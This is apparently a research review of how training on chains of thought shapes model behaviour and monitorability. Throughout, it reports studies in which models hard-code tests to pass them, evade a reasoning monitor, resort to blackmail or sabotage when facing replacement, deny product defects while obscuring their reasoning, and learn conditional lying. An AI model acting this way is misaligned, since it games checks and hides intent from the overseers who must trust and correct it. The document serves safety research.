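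Anthropic used a similar procedure to improve a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor's work. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refused to use such means, but this reduced the rate of misconduct on three similar tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts, adding instructions to the system prompt that made the model more likely to discuss ethics and values in its responses. As in the hacking experiment, they removed these instructions before training and kept only transcripts with acceptable actions. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

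The demonstrated actions were acceptable in both datasets, so the written reasons seem to have made much of the difference. However, the model's extended thinking was off, and the reasons appeared in the visible explanation to the user. The study therefore shows that training on explanations can change actions, but not that the explanations have to be in a chain of thought.

Adding reasoning to training examples can also limit the damage from bad outputs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on examples of obvious lies, with a prompt that made lying acceptable. The models behaved well on standard tests but badly when a later prompt resembled the one used in training. When another model wrote the examples, including reasoning in them reduced this misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

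These studies vary the text that a model imitates, but they don't directly examine the computation that produces the text, which is what Turner's claim is about. In *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a commenter on the hacking result distinguishes the claim that what a model writes before its answer affects how it generalises from the claim that the reason it produces those tokens does. The commenter considers the first claim better supported, because a training update strengthens whatever computation most easily makes the tokens more likely, which may not be the computation that originally produced them.

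In the hacking experiment, the two computations very probably differed. GPT-4o-mini originally wrote about passing the tests at least partly because the system prompt told it to. That prompt was removed during training, so the model had to learn to write the same sentences for some other reason. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imitating a line of reasoning changes behaviour, but weak evidence that training reinforced the original cause of that reasoning.

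The post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* claims that many reasoning patterns are leftovers of training that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. It says this can be true even when the reasoning correctly states why the model answered as it did. Such leftovers can arise because the policy gradient reinforces padding along with the useful steps.

A better test of the second claim would keep the text fixed and vary the reasons behind it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Before fine-tuning, one copy trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Both then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred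 cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on the documents and then the cheese conversations. The conversations therefore seem to have strengthened whichever value the model had learned to associate with the preferences, although they never gave that value as a reason. This supports the broader claim about reasons, at least in a toy setting where the researchers supplied the reasons. In a more realistic test of agents facing replacement, training on explanatory documents and then fine-tuning without chains of thought led to less misconduct than deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes on chains of thought but here used no such documents. With much more fine-tuning data, however, deliberative alignment caught up on one of the two models.

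### Inserting text into the reasoning

If imitated reasoning changes a model's outputs through the reasoning it later writes, altering that reasoning directly should also change the outputs. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this without any training. They asked three open models for lists with a predictable member, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then started the model's chain of thought with a sentence saying it should leave Einstein out, and let the model continue.

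The sentence gave either a plausible reason (for example, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or an extreme one (that Einstein was human and the model hated humans). The researchers used 50 such questions and collected 100 answers per model for each condition. If the model left out the expected item, they asked why.

| Model | Item included, nothing inserted | Item included, plausible reason | Item included, extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason |
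| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Extreme reasons lowered the share of lists that included the expected item by 73 to 92 percentage points, and plausible reasons lowered it by 56 to 93. The chain of thought therefore affected the choice rather than just describing one already made. When asked about the omission, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields, so questioning a model afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning.

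The insertions are stronger evidence that a plan stated in the reasoning affects the output than that the reasons given for it do. Each insertion named the item and said to avoid it, so the model could follow the instruction and ignore the justification. Absurd justifications worked about as well as sensible ones in the Qwen models and better in DeepSeek-R1. The absurd insertions were also more emphatic, with capital letters and a repeated "NO Einstein", which may explain why they worked better in DeepSeek-R1.

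Inserted text doesn't always have such a strong effect. In EleutherAI's insertion experiment, openings in gpt-oss's own wording often produced exploits, but reasoning written by Claude rarely did. A short, explicit instruction about a list is presumably easier to follow than another model's half-finished plan for a program. EleutherAI's result is the closer parallel to the hacking experiment because it concerns the same kind of behaviour. Together, the two studies make it plausible that GPT-4o-mini hacked more because it had learned to write more about the tests, though nobody has edited that model's reasoning to check.

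### Learning from reasoning that fails

Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can also be worth imitating. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make reasoning models write less on easy problems. They had a model write a chain of thought for each of 1,000 hard problems, then cut each chain down to the part that a companion model without long reasoning needed to reach the correct answer. The training example contained almost no reasoning if the companion needed no help, and the whole chain if the companion failed even with help.

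Fan and colleagues compared training on all 1,000 examples with training on only the 421 whose reasoning had reached the correct answer. Training on the full set gave 50.0% accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 43.3% for the filtered set. On HMMT25, from another maths competition, the figures were 53.3% and 33.3%. The researchers conclude that failed attempts still teach a model how to break down a problem, check intermediate results and correct itself.

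This evidence is suggestive at best. Each benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gap is two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25. The full set was more than twice as large, and the filter removed most of the long attempts at difficult problems. A comparison with 421 randomly chosen examples would help separate the effect of wrong answers from the effects of quantity and difficulty. The paper is also unclear about which answers the model imitated, because its formula ends every example with the correct answer, while its discussion refers to incorrect final answers. The original model scored 73.3% on AIME25 before this training. The failed attempts may have limited the loss in accuracy from shorter reasoning, but they didn't make the model better at that benchmark.

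### Learning from reasoning about another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *Beyond Semantics* that reasoning need not be correct. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The chain of thought was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Each line records that the algorithm has added a cell to its list of candidates or finished with one, along with the distance travelled to reach it and an estimate of the distance left. Unlike reasoning in English, such a log can be checked exactly by a program that replays it. The log is valid only if every step is legal and the steps lead to the path in the answer.

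Some models trained on mazes with their correct logs. Others trained on swapped logs, where each maze had the log of an unrelated maze but its own correct path as the answer. Every model trained on 500,000 examples. The table shows how often each model found a path that works. The corridor mazes have no loops, while the random-wall mazes and the caves can have them.

| Training data | Corridor mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Random-wall mazes | Caves |
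| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor mazes, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Corridor mazes, correct logs | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Corridor mazes, swapped logs | 83.3% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall mazes, correct logs | 40.8% | 19.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped logs | 45.8% | 29.0% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Adding logs to the training data helped enormously, but on corridor mazes it made little difference whether each log matched its maze. On random-wall mazes and caves, models trained on logs swapped in from other mazes did much better than models trained on the correct logs. The models trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log. Models trained on correct logs sometimes found a working path after writing an invalid log, more often on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with longer searches than any in training, only about half of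 the correct paths followed a valid log.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct paths didn't restore the connection between the logs and the paths. The model trained on correct logs of random-wall mazes improved from 56% to 89% accuracy on such mazes, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. The model trained on swapped logs of corridor mazes reached 99.5% accuracy on corridor mazes, but its logs were still invalid.

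In models trained on a mix of correct and swapped logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped logs increased, eventually matching or exceeding that of the model trained only on correct logs. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, likewise suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern to fit.

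One possible explanation is that a correct log contains the path, so a model can learn to copy the path from the log, and any mistake in a long log carries over into the answer. A swapped log contains no information about the path, so the model has to learn to find it from the maze itself. With a mixture, neither strategy works reliably. This account fits the results, but it doesn't explain why swapped logs beat training on paths alone by more than 70 points. The extra tokens may let the model do more computation before it answers. The logs may also teach it general facts about the grid, such as which cells are neighbours. Training on a string of identical filler tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

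Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They claim only that intermediate text can improve answers without having a meaning for readers, not that it can never have one.

### When the content matters

The maze results show that when training on chains of thought improves a model's answers, this doesn't prove that the model has learned the method they describe, or that the steps had to be correct. The results don't show whether reasoning can affect the choice between two outputs that a model is equally able to produce. In the hacking experiment, GPT-4o-mini had such a choice between writing an honest function and a special-cased one, and its reasoning leaned towards one of them.

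The two kinds of model also learned different associations in training. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing that a stated plan to get around a test tends to come before code that does so. The maze models trained from scratch had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and learned only from their training data, in which a swapped log was unrelated to the path. Nothing in that data would have taught them to use the log's content in their answers.

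Both sets of results support the claim that training on a line of reasoning makes it more common and moves outputs towards whatever the model already associates with it. The stronger claim, that training reinforces the computation behind the text, remains mostly untested. The cheese experiment gives it some support, but the hacking experiment can't settle it. Shuffling the reasoning between problems in the hacking data would help test it. If hacking still rose, the model would have learned a general inclination to hack from the talk about tests, even when the reasoning didn't fit the problem.

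Valmeekam and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on chains of thought for safety monitoring in critical settings and prefer to check the outputs independently. Their results justify distrusting a trace that only looks like competent work. They are a weaker argument against monitoring for stated intentions, because the insertion experiments show that models often act on the intentions in their traces. The absence of a stated intention is much weaker evidence that the output is safe.

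The hacking result shows that checking the outputs in a fine-tuning dataset isn't enough. Developers could also remove examples with suspicious reasoning. One commenter gave an 80% chance that removing the examples that state an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the part of the effect that transfers between models. Azarbal noted that going further and using a chain-of-thought monitor as a reward could also teach the model to hide its plans.

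## Rewarding or imitating good reasoning directly

Azarbal's concern about hidden plans applies to any reward computed from the chain of thought. Developers still train the chain of thought directly when they want correct steps, readable or shorter reasoning, or careful thinking about safety rules. The result depends partly on whether the desired property is a property of the text itself. A program can measure the language and length of a chain of thought exactly. A reader who knows the subject can usually tell from the text whether a step is valid, though this takes more work. No reader can tell from the text alone whether a stated reason produced the answer.

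### Correct steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a network that scores the steps of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as a model that estimates the probability that each step $z_t$ is correct, given the problem and the steps so far:

$$q_t = P(c_t = 1 \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t).$$

The label $c_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The training data mark only the first error, because correctness can become ambiguous after that, since a later step may follow logically from a false premise.

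*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for step labels, using problems from the MATH benchmark. In one comparison, Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and used a large process reward model (PRM) in place of human annotators. They trained reward models on the same solutions, labeled with either a verdict on each step, a single verdict on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Final-answer checks, which accept solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, did worse than whole-solution verdicts. Lightman and colleagues suspect that MATH exaggerates this weakness, so they prefer to compare step labels with whole-solution verdicts, even though step labels have a smaller advantage there.

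*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision at about 8% over outcome supervision. It also notes the significant labour cost of having people check every step.

In those tests the reward model judged finished solutions. A developer can also use a PRM to train the model that writes them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version, in which each step earns $r_t = \log q_t$. If $q_t$ is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, the rewards add up to the log-probability that the solution contains no error:

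$$\sum_t \log q_t = \log \prod_t q_t = \log P(\text{no error}).$$

Every term in this total is negative unless the PRM is certain that the step is correct, so each extra step lowers the reward. Ten steps with $q_t = 0.95$ give a total of −0.51, and twenty give −1.03. A model can therefore raise its reward by merging or omitting steps. If the developer instead gives a positive reward for each correct step, the model can raise its reward by adding easy steps that don't help solve the problem.

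The labels are a further difficulty. Human judgements are expensive, so many researchers estimate them by sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method. A model writes $N$ continuations from a partial solution, and the latest step gets the fraction that reach the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[y^{(i)} = y^*\big].$$

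*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) discusses Math-Shepherd, which labels each step with the fraction of sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. This fraction estimates the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. If a model remembers the answer to a problem, 14 of 16 continuations might reach it even after a false step, and that step would score 0.875. A correct step towards a solution that the model can't finish would score zero. Sampled labels can therefore reward miracle steps, as outcome rewards do, because both depend on whether the model reaches the right answer.

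*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids the sampling by scoring each step on how much it raises the model's probability for the right answer relative to a wrong one. This cuts the time and computation needed for labelling by more than 80%. PRIME, another method in the survey, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on new attempts during training. Both methods greatly reduce the work of producing step rewards, but they still score steps by their relation to the answer.

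Developers can also ask a language model to judge the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such judges can give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. When researchers trained judges only for accurate verdicts, the judges' reasons agreed less with human reasons, which is the same problem that outcome rewards create in the models being judged. Rewarding the judges' reasons as well reversed this decline.

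DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs while developing R1 and abandoned them. It explained that general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps, and that automated labels may be unreliable while manual ones don't scale. It also said that a model in training will exploit a learned reward model, and that retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek-AI still found PRMs good at ranking finished answers. That fits the results of Lightman and colleagues, since choosing among a fixed set of solutions gives a model no opportunity to learn the grader's weaknesses.

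Work from 2026 mostly accepts this diagnosis. *VeriGate* (2026) considers process reward models problematic as the main reward, because models trained on their scores can exploit systematic quirks in those scores without reasoning any better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

One response is to make the step reward depend on the outcome. Posterior GRPO, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes it, rewards the quality of reasoning about code only when the final program is correct. In the earlier example, planning around the tests (style A) passed 90% of the time and planning a general solution (style B) 50%. If the developer pays the bonus $\lambda$ for style B only when the code passes, the gradient becomes

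$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = (0.4 - 0.5\lambda)\,p(1-p).$$

The bonus now has to exceed 0.8 before the model moves towards style B, compared with 0.4 for an unconditional bonus. The advantage is that the model can't earn the bonus with fine-sounding reasoning followed by broken code, though it can still earn it by hard-coding after a general plan.

The marking schemes that Mang and colleagues used against miracle steps are an example of rubric rewards, which give the grader specific things to check in each problem. They worked much better than outcome rewards in that study, but the developer needs a scheme for every problem, and schemes are easier to obtain for competition maths than for open-ended work. A good scheme also makes it harder for a model to earn the reward by sounding competent, although the model could still learn to satisfy the scheme's wording.

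### Readability and length

DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency reward is a much simpler case. The developer wanted text in one language and the reward measures exactly that, so the model has little room to earn a high reward without doing what the developer wanted.

The reward for consistent language slightly reduced performance, probably because it discourages switching languages even when switching helps the model reach the answer. Readable text should also help a monitor, but the reward can't detect a false step because it measures only language.

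Length penalties have a less predictable effect on monitoring. If the developer subtracts a small amount $\mu$ for each token of reasoning, the total reward is $R(y) - \mu |z|$, where $|z|$ is the number of reasoning tokens. A passage of $n$ tokens then increases the expected total reward only if it raises the expected outcome reward by more than $\mu n$.

In an invented example where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, a 2,000-token derivation incurs a penalty of 0.2. Training keeps it if it raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.4. A 500-token check that raises the chance by only 0.03 incurs a penalty of 0.05, so training removes it. A 30-token admission that the answer came from a hint incurs a penalty of 0.003 and doesn't make a correct answer more likely, so training also discourages it, but so weakly that random variation could easily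 outweigh the effect.

A length penalty discourages text that a model tends to write but doesn't need for the task, while leaving much of the text it does need. Korbak and colleagues call these propensity and necessity. The text written from propensity includes padding, but also many remarks that a monitor would find useful. Korbak and colleagues worry that a length penalty might make a model shortcut important reasoning steps. If a model can do a calculation in its activations, the penalty rewards it for leaving the calculation out of the text.

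The evidence on shorter reasoning is mixed. The 2026 study of efficient reasoning training mentioned earlier concluded that such training does not always harm faithfulness and monitorability. In the Hint Tuning experiment, training the model to imitate shortened chains of thought greatly reduced its accuracy on competition maths. Those chains were probably too short for many of the problems. A length penalty that depended on whether the answer was correct would at least have reflected the failures.

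### Imitating reasoning about safety rules

When developers train a model for safe behavior, they want its reasoning to change what it does. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering.

OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave this model safety-related requests with the relevant rules, and the model wrote chains of thought that referred to the rules. A second model, which also had the rules, filtered the results. OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model learned to recall the rules when they weren't in the prompt.

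Azarbal and colleagues used the same procedure in the hacking experiment, with a prompt about passing tests. OpenAI used the procedure to train a model to think about safety rules habitually.

A model that also had access to the rules then provided the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from this grader to avoid rewarding deceptive reasoning. Deliberative alignment therefore trains the reasoning directly by imitation, then reinforces whatever reasoning leads to compliant answers.

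In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes it in its chain of thought and finds that the user is asking about untraceable payments for a porn site, to keep the police from finding the owner. It writes that the policy forbids helping with wrongdoing and that the encoding is a trick, then refuses. A model without a chain of thought would have had to do all of this before writing its first word.

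OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Doing both is a real improvement, because it's easy to make a model safer by having it refuse more. But o1 also differed from these models in many ways besides its safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from imitating the reasoning.

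thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, praises the method for following a written policy and rejects it as a main strategy for alignment. On this view, it helps a model with good aims to avoid mistakes within a set of rules, but helps a model with bad aims to do the wrong thing more effectively. The post also points out that the jailbreaks in the tests targeted models that didn't reason about the rules, so attackers might do better once they adapt.

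In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers and trained six non-reasoning models to imitate their safety reasoning. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers also severely weakened their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general ability after imitating a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

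The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that, for a significant share of the prompts a student had failed on a single try, more than half of the responses were safe. The student's activations were also closer to those of the original, untrained model for unsafe responses than for safe ones. This suggests that the old behaviour remained alongside the new reasoning and sometimes determined the answer.

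The researchers used this finding to choose, from eight responses, the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. With a fixed choice of layer, this cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The method also helped after further reinforcement learning, so the old behaviour had survived that stage. They describe the loss in general ability as minimal, but scores fell by about 8% on grade-school maths and 11% on a general-knowledge test. OpenAI's models were much larger and imitated reasoning from models in their own family, so they may retain less of their earlier behaviour.

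### SafeChain

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of safety examples with chains of thought. They took 50,000 requests, both harmful and harmless, from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that includes many jailbreaks. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered each request five times. The researchers kept a request only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, approved all five responses. They then chose one response at random for each remaining request, which gave them 40,000 examples.

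They fine-tuned two smaller R1 models on this data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which included no chain of thought. The table shows the share of responses to two sets of harmful prompts that Llama-Guard judged safe, followed by accuracy on maths and coding.

| Model | Training data | StrongReject, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
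| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B | None added | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| | Answers only | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| | SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 39.6% |
| R1-8B | None added | 46.6% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| | Answers only | 98.1% | 97.2% | 70.0% | 17.4% |
| | SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 83.2% | 40.5% |

Training on SafeChain made the models somewhat safer and largely preserved their abilities. Training on answers alone made them far safer but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half, although it improved both models' scores on HumanEval, another coding benchmark.

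Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety of the answer-only models to GPT-3.5's strict moderation, but the models may also be safer because they skip their reasoning. When the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block into R1-7B's responses, without any training, 99.7% of its StrongReject responses were safe. Twist and colleagues found that answer-only fine-tuning often teaches models to skip their reasoning, which should also make them worse at hard coding problems. Counting how many of the answer-only models' responses still contained reasoning would test this explanation.

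SafeChain's weaker gains may come from its teacher model and its filter, so they don't show that imitating safe reasoning is ineffective. The teacher, which wrote the training examples, was safe on only 55.3% of StrongReject prompts and 67.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, and its students ended up close to those figures. The filter also removed the requests on which the teacher was unreliable, where students most need good examples. It kept 88% of the harmless requests but only 69% of the plainly harmful ones. A stronger teacher, or a filter that kept one good response to a difficult request, might do better.

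### Teaching reasons outside the chain of thought

Anthropic's 2026 work on Claude suggests that a developer can teach a model reasons without writing them into the chain of thought. The examples in *Teaching Claude Why*, described earlier, gave the reasons in explanations to the user. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of misconduct further, to about 1%, by expanding the training set of scenarios similar to the test from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens.

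They then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of very different data. In these conversations the user, not Claude, faces an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives advice in line with its constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants it to have. The reasons in the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer against the relevant part of the constitution, and without this revision the rate of misconduct was 19%.

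Training on the advice data probably also generalizes more broadly than training on scenarios resembling the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios.

In a second method, Anthropic trained models on documents instead of conversations. The documents included texts about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well, some of them narrating the character's thoughts. This training reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues value documents partly because they can show careful thinking without putting scratchpad reasoning into the model directly.

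These methods apply no reward or imitation loss to the chain of thought, but they can still change it. In a sample from the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice data listed its options and rejected blackmail as a violation of its values, whereas models without that training often reasoned towards it. Anthropic wanted this change, but one sample can't establish whether the new reasoning caused the better behaviour, or how informative the reasoning would be if the model did misbehave.

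### What a grader of text can't reward

Suppose a developer adds a reward $G(z)$ for how the reasoning reads to the outcome reward $R(y)$. The total is

$$R(y) + \lambda G(z).$$

No term in the training objective depends on the reasoning and the output together, so the output doesn't have to follow from the reasoning, as with the bonus for style B. A grader that reads both can catch an obvious mismatch, but it can't detect that the model took its answer from a hint if the reasoning is a good argument for that answer, because the two agree.

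Jiang and colleagues classified the reasoning and the answers of several R1 models separately. On StrongReject, 4% of responses with safe reasoning had unsafe answers, compared with 61% of those with unsafe reasoning, so the reasoning was a good guide to whether the answer was safe.

If a developer penalises reasoning that the classifier flags until half of it reads as safe, the reward for the reasoning is the same whether or not the answers also change. If they do, unsafe answers fall from 36.5% of responses to about 20%. If only the wording of the reasoning changes, unsafe answers stay at 36.5%, and the share of responses with safe-looking reasoning that end in an unsafe answer rises from 4% to 27%. A monitor that relies on the text would then miss far more unsafe answers.

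Such a penalty would also discourage some good behaviour. In 22% of the StrongReject responses, the reasoning was unsafe but the answer was safe. Jiang and colleagues think this sometimes happens because the model reflects and corrects itself.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) found in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that training on preferences can also make chain-of-thought explanations less faithful. They trace this to the reward model, which has to score both the response and the explanation but can't detect whether the explanation matches what produced the answer. Their remedy, one of several ways to tie reasoning to output, is to give the reward model evidence about what influenced the answer.

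OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that light pressure on the chain of thought improved models, but strong pressure made their reasoning less informative to a monitor.

### Whether a small loss is worth it

Training the reasoning may still be justified in some cases. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve monitorability, but they say that a small decrease could be justified if process supervision dramatically improved alignment. They also warn that a firm commitment not to train the chain of thought might rule out more effective safety measures. A model trained to reason well about its rules may plan less misconduct in the first place, whereas a monitor can catch misconduct only after the model has begun to plan it.

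The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* develops this reply. All alignment training uses imperfect measures of good behaviour, including ratings of visible outputs, so the author sees a case for training on more of them. The post cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow such training on behaviour but forbid it on a model's internals. He thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers don't yet have. The post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

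I think Nanda is right that this is an empirical question, but developers use the chain of thought, unlike the output, to check whether training on outputs has worked. If they train on the chain of thought too, they need another way to tell whether the model has improved or merely writes better. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts this point and proposes using some measures for training and keeping others for evaluation.

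The size of the loss also matters, and it may sometimes be small. OpenAI accidentally graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. That condition still allows deliberative alignment if its benefits are large enough. To show this, a developer would need to compare models trained with and without the imitated reasoning, in situations far from the training data and with a monitor not used in training.

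## Training the chain of thought to be informative about the output

If a developer rewards good outputs and good-looking reasoning separately, a model can get both rewards without its reasoning matching its output. The developer can instead reward the model for how well its chain of thought predicts the output that follows, regardless of the quality of either. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used such a reward in a separate stage after a model's other training in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

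### Mutual information between reasoning and output

Conditional mutual information measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the prompt. In the notation used so far,

$$I(Z; Y \mid x) = \sum_{z,\,y} \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the output averaged over all chains of thought the model might have written. The logarithm is positive when a chain of thought makes its output more likely than this average and negative when it makes the output less likely.

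Suppose that in the vowel problem the model writes one of two plans equally often, either to count the vowels or to return 3 for "banana". It then writes either a general program or a hard-coded one.

| What the model does | Hard-codes after the general plan | Hard-codes after the "banana" plan | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the plan | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Usually follows the plan | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
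| Ignores the plan | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Always hard-codes | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

In the second row, a program that follows the plan contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits and one that doesn't contributes $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.53 bits. The fourth row scores as high as the first because mutual information depends on predictability, not on what the words mean.

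A real model can write far too many texts to sum over, so Anwar and colleagues estimate the quantity from a group of $n$ responses to the same prompt. Response $i$ earns

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{\pi}_i},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens and $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the output's average probability across the group's $n$ chains of thought. The trainer computes how probable the output is after its own chain of thought, then after each of the others in the group. This needs no extra samples, because the training method already draws a group of responses per prompt. The output's own chain of thought is part of the average, so the logarithm can't exceed $\log n$, or 3 bits for a group of eight.

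The researchers made two additions. They capped the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. They also limited how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought may move from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as measured by the chi-squared divergence

$$\sum_y \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, z)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, z)}.$$

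This makes it hard to give old words a new meaning. Suppose the starting model hard-codes 10% of the time after the general plan. Raising that to 90% gives a divergence of 7.1, whereas lowering it to 1% gives 0.09. The divergence limits in the experiments were mostly between 0.4 and 1.

The mutual-information update acts only on the reasoning tokens, and the update that enforces the limit acts only on the output tokens. Training therefore works mainly by changing which chains of thought the model writes. A model that hides its hard-coding can become more predictable in two ways, and the objective favours neither. It can admit the plan, which the paper calls revelation, or write honest reasoning that leads to honest code, called replacement.

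### Repairing three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less useful to a monitor.

They degraded the first model, gpt-oss-120b, by rewarding shorter responses. A judge model scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable it was, and the combined score on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broad knowledge test and only 24% on AIME maths problems, so the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for this model. Scores from two other judge models also improved on the science questions. However, a reward for longer reasoning did about as well here, so much of the recovery may come from the restored length.

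The second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had learned to hard-code answers to visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The third was a customer-support agent built on gpt-oss-120b. The researchers had trained it, using a method from Haskins and colleagues, on invented documents that first taught it to deny known product defects and then described a monitor and the threat of shutdown. It kept denying defects but wrote less about why, even though none of the documents contained an example of obscured reasoning.

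| Model | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding model | Programs that hack the visible tests | 86% | 27% |
| | Programs that pass all tests | 11% | 49% |
| | Hacks the monitor caught | 1% | 37% |
| | False alarms | 3% | 4% |
| Support agent | Answers that deny a known defect | 56% | 25% |
| | Answers that disclose it | 17% | 75% |
| | Denials the monitor caught | 40% | 93% |
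| | False alarms | 9% | 1% |

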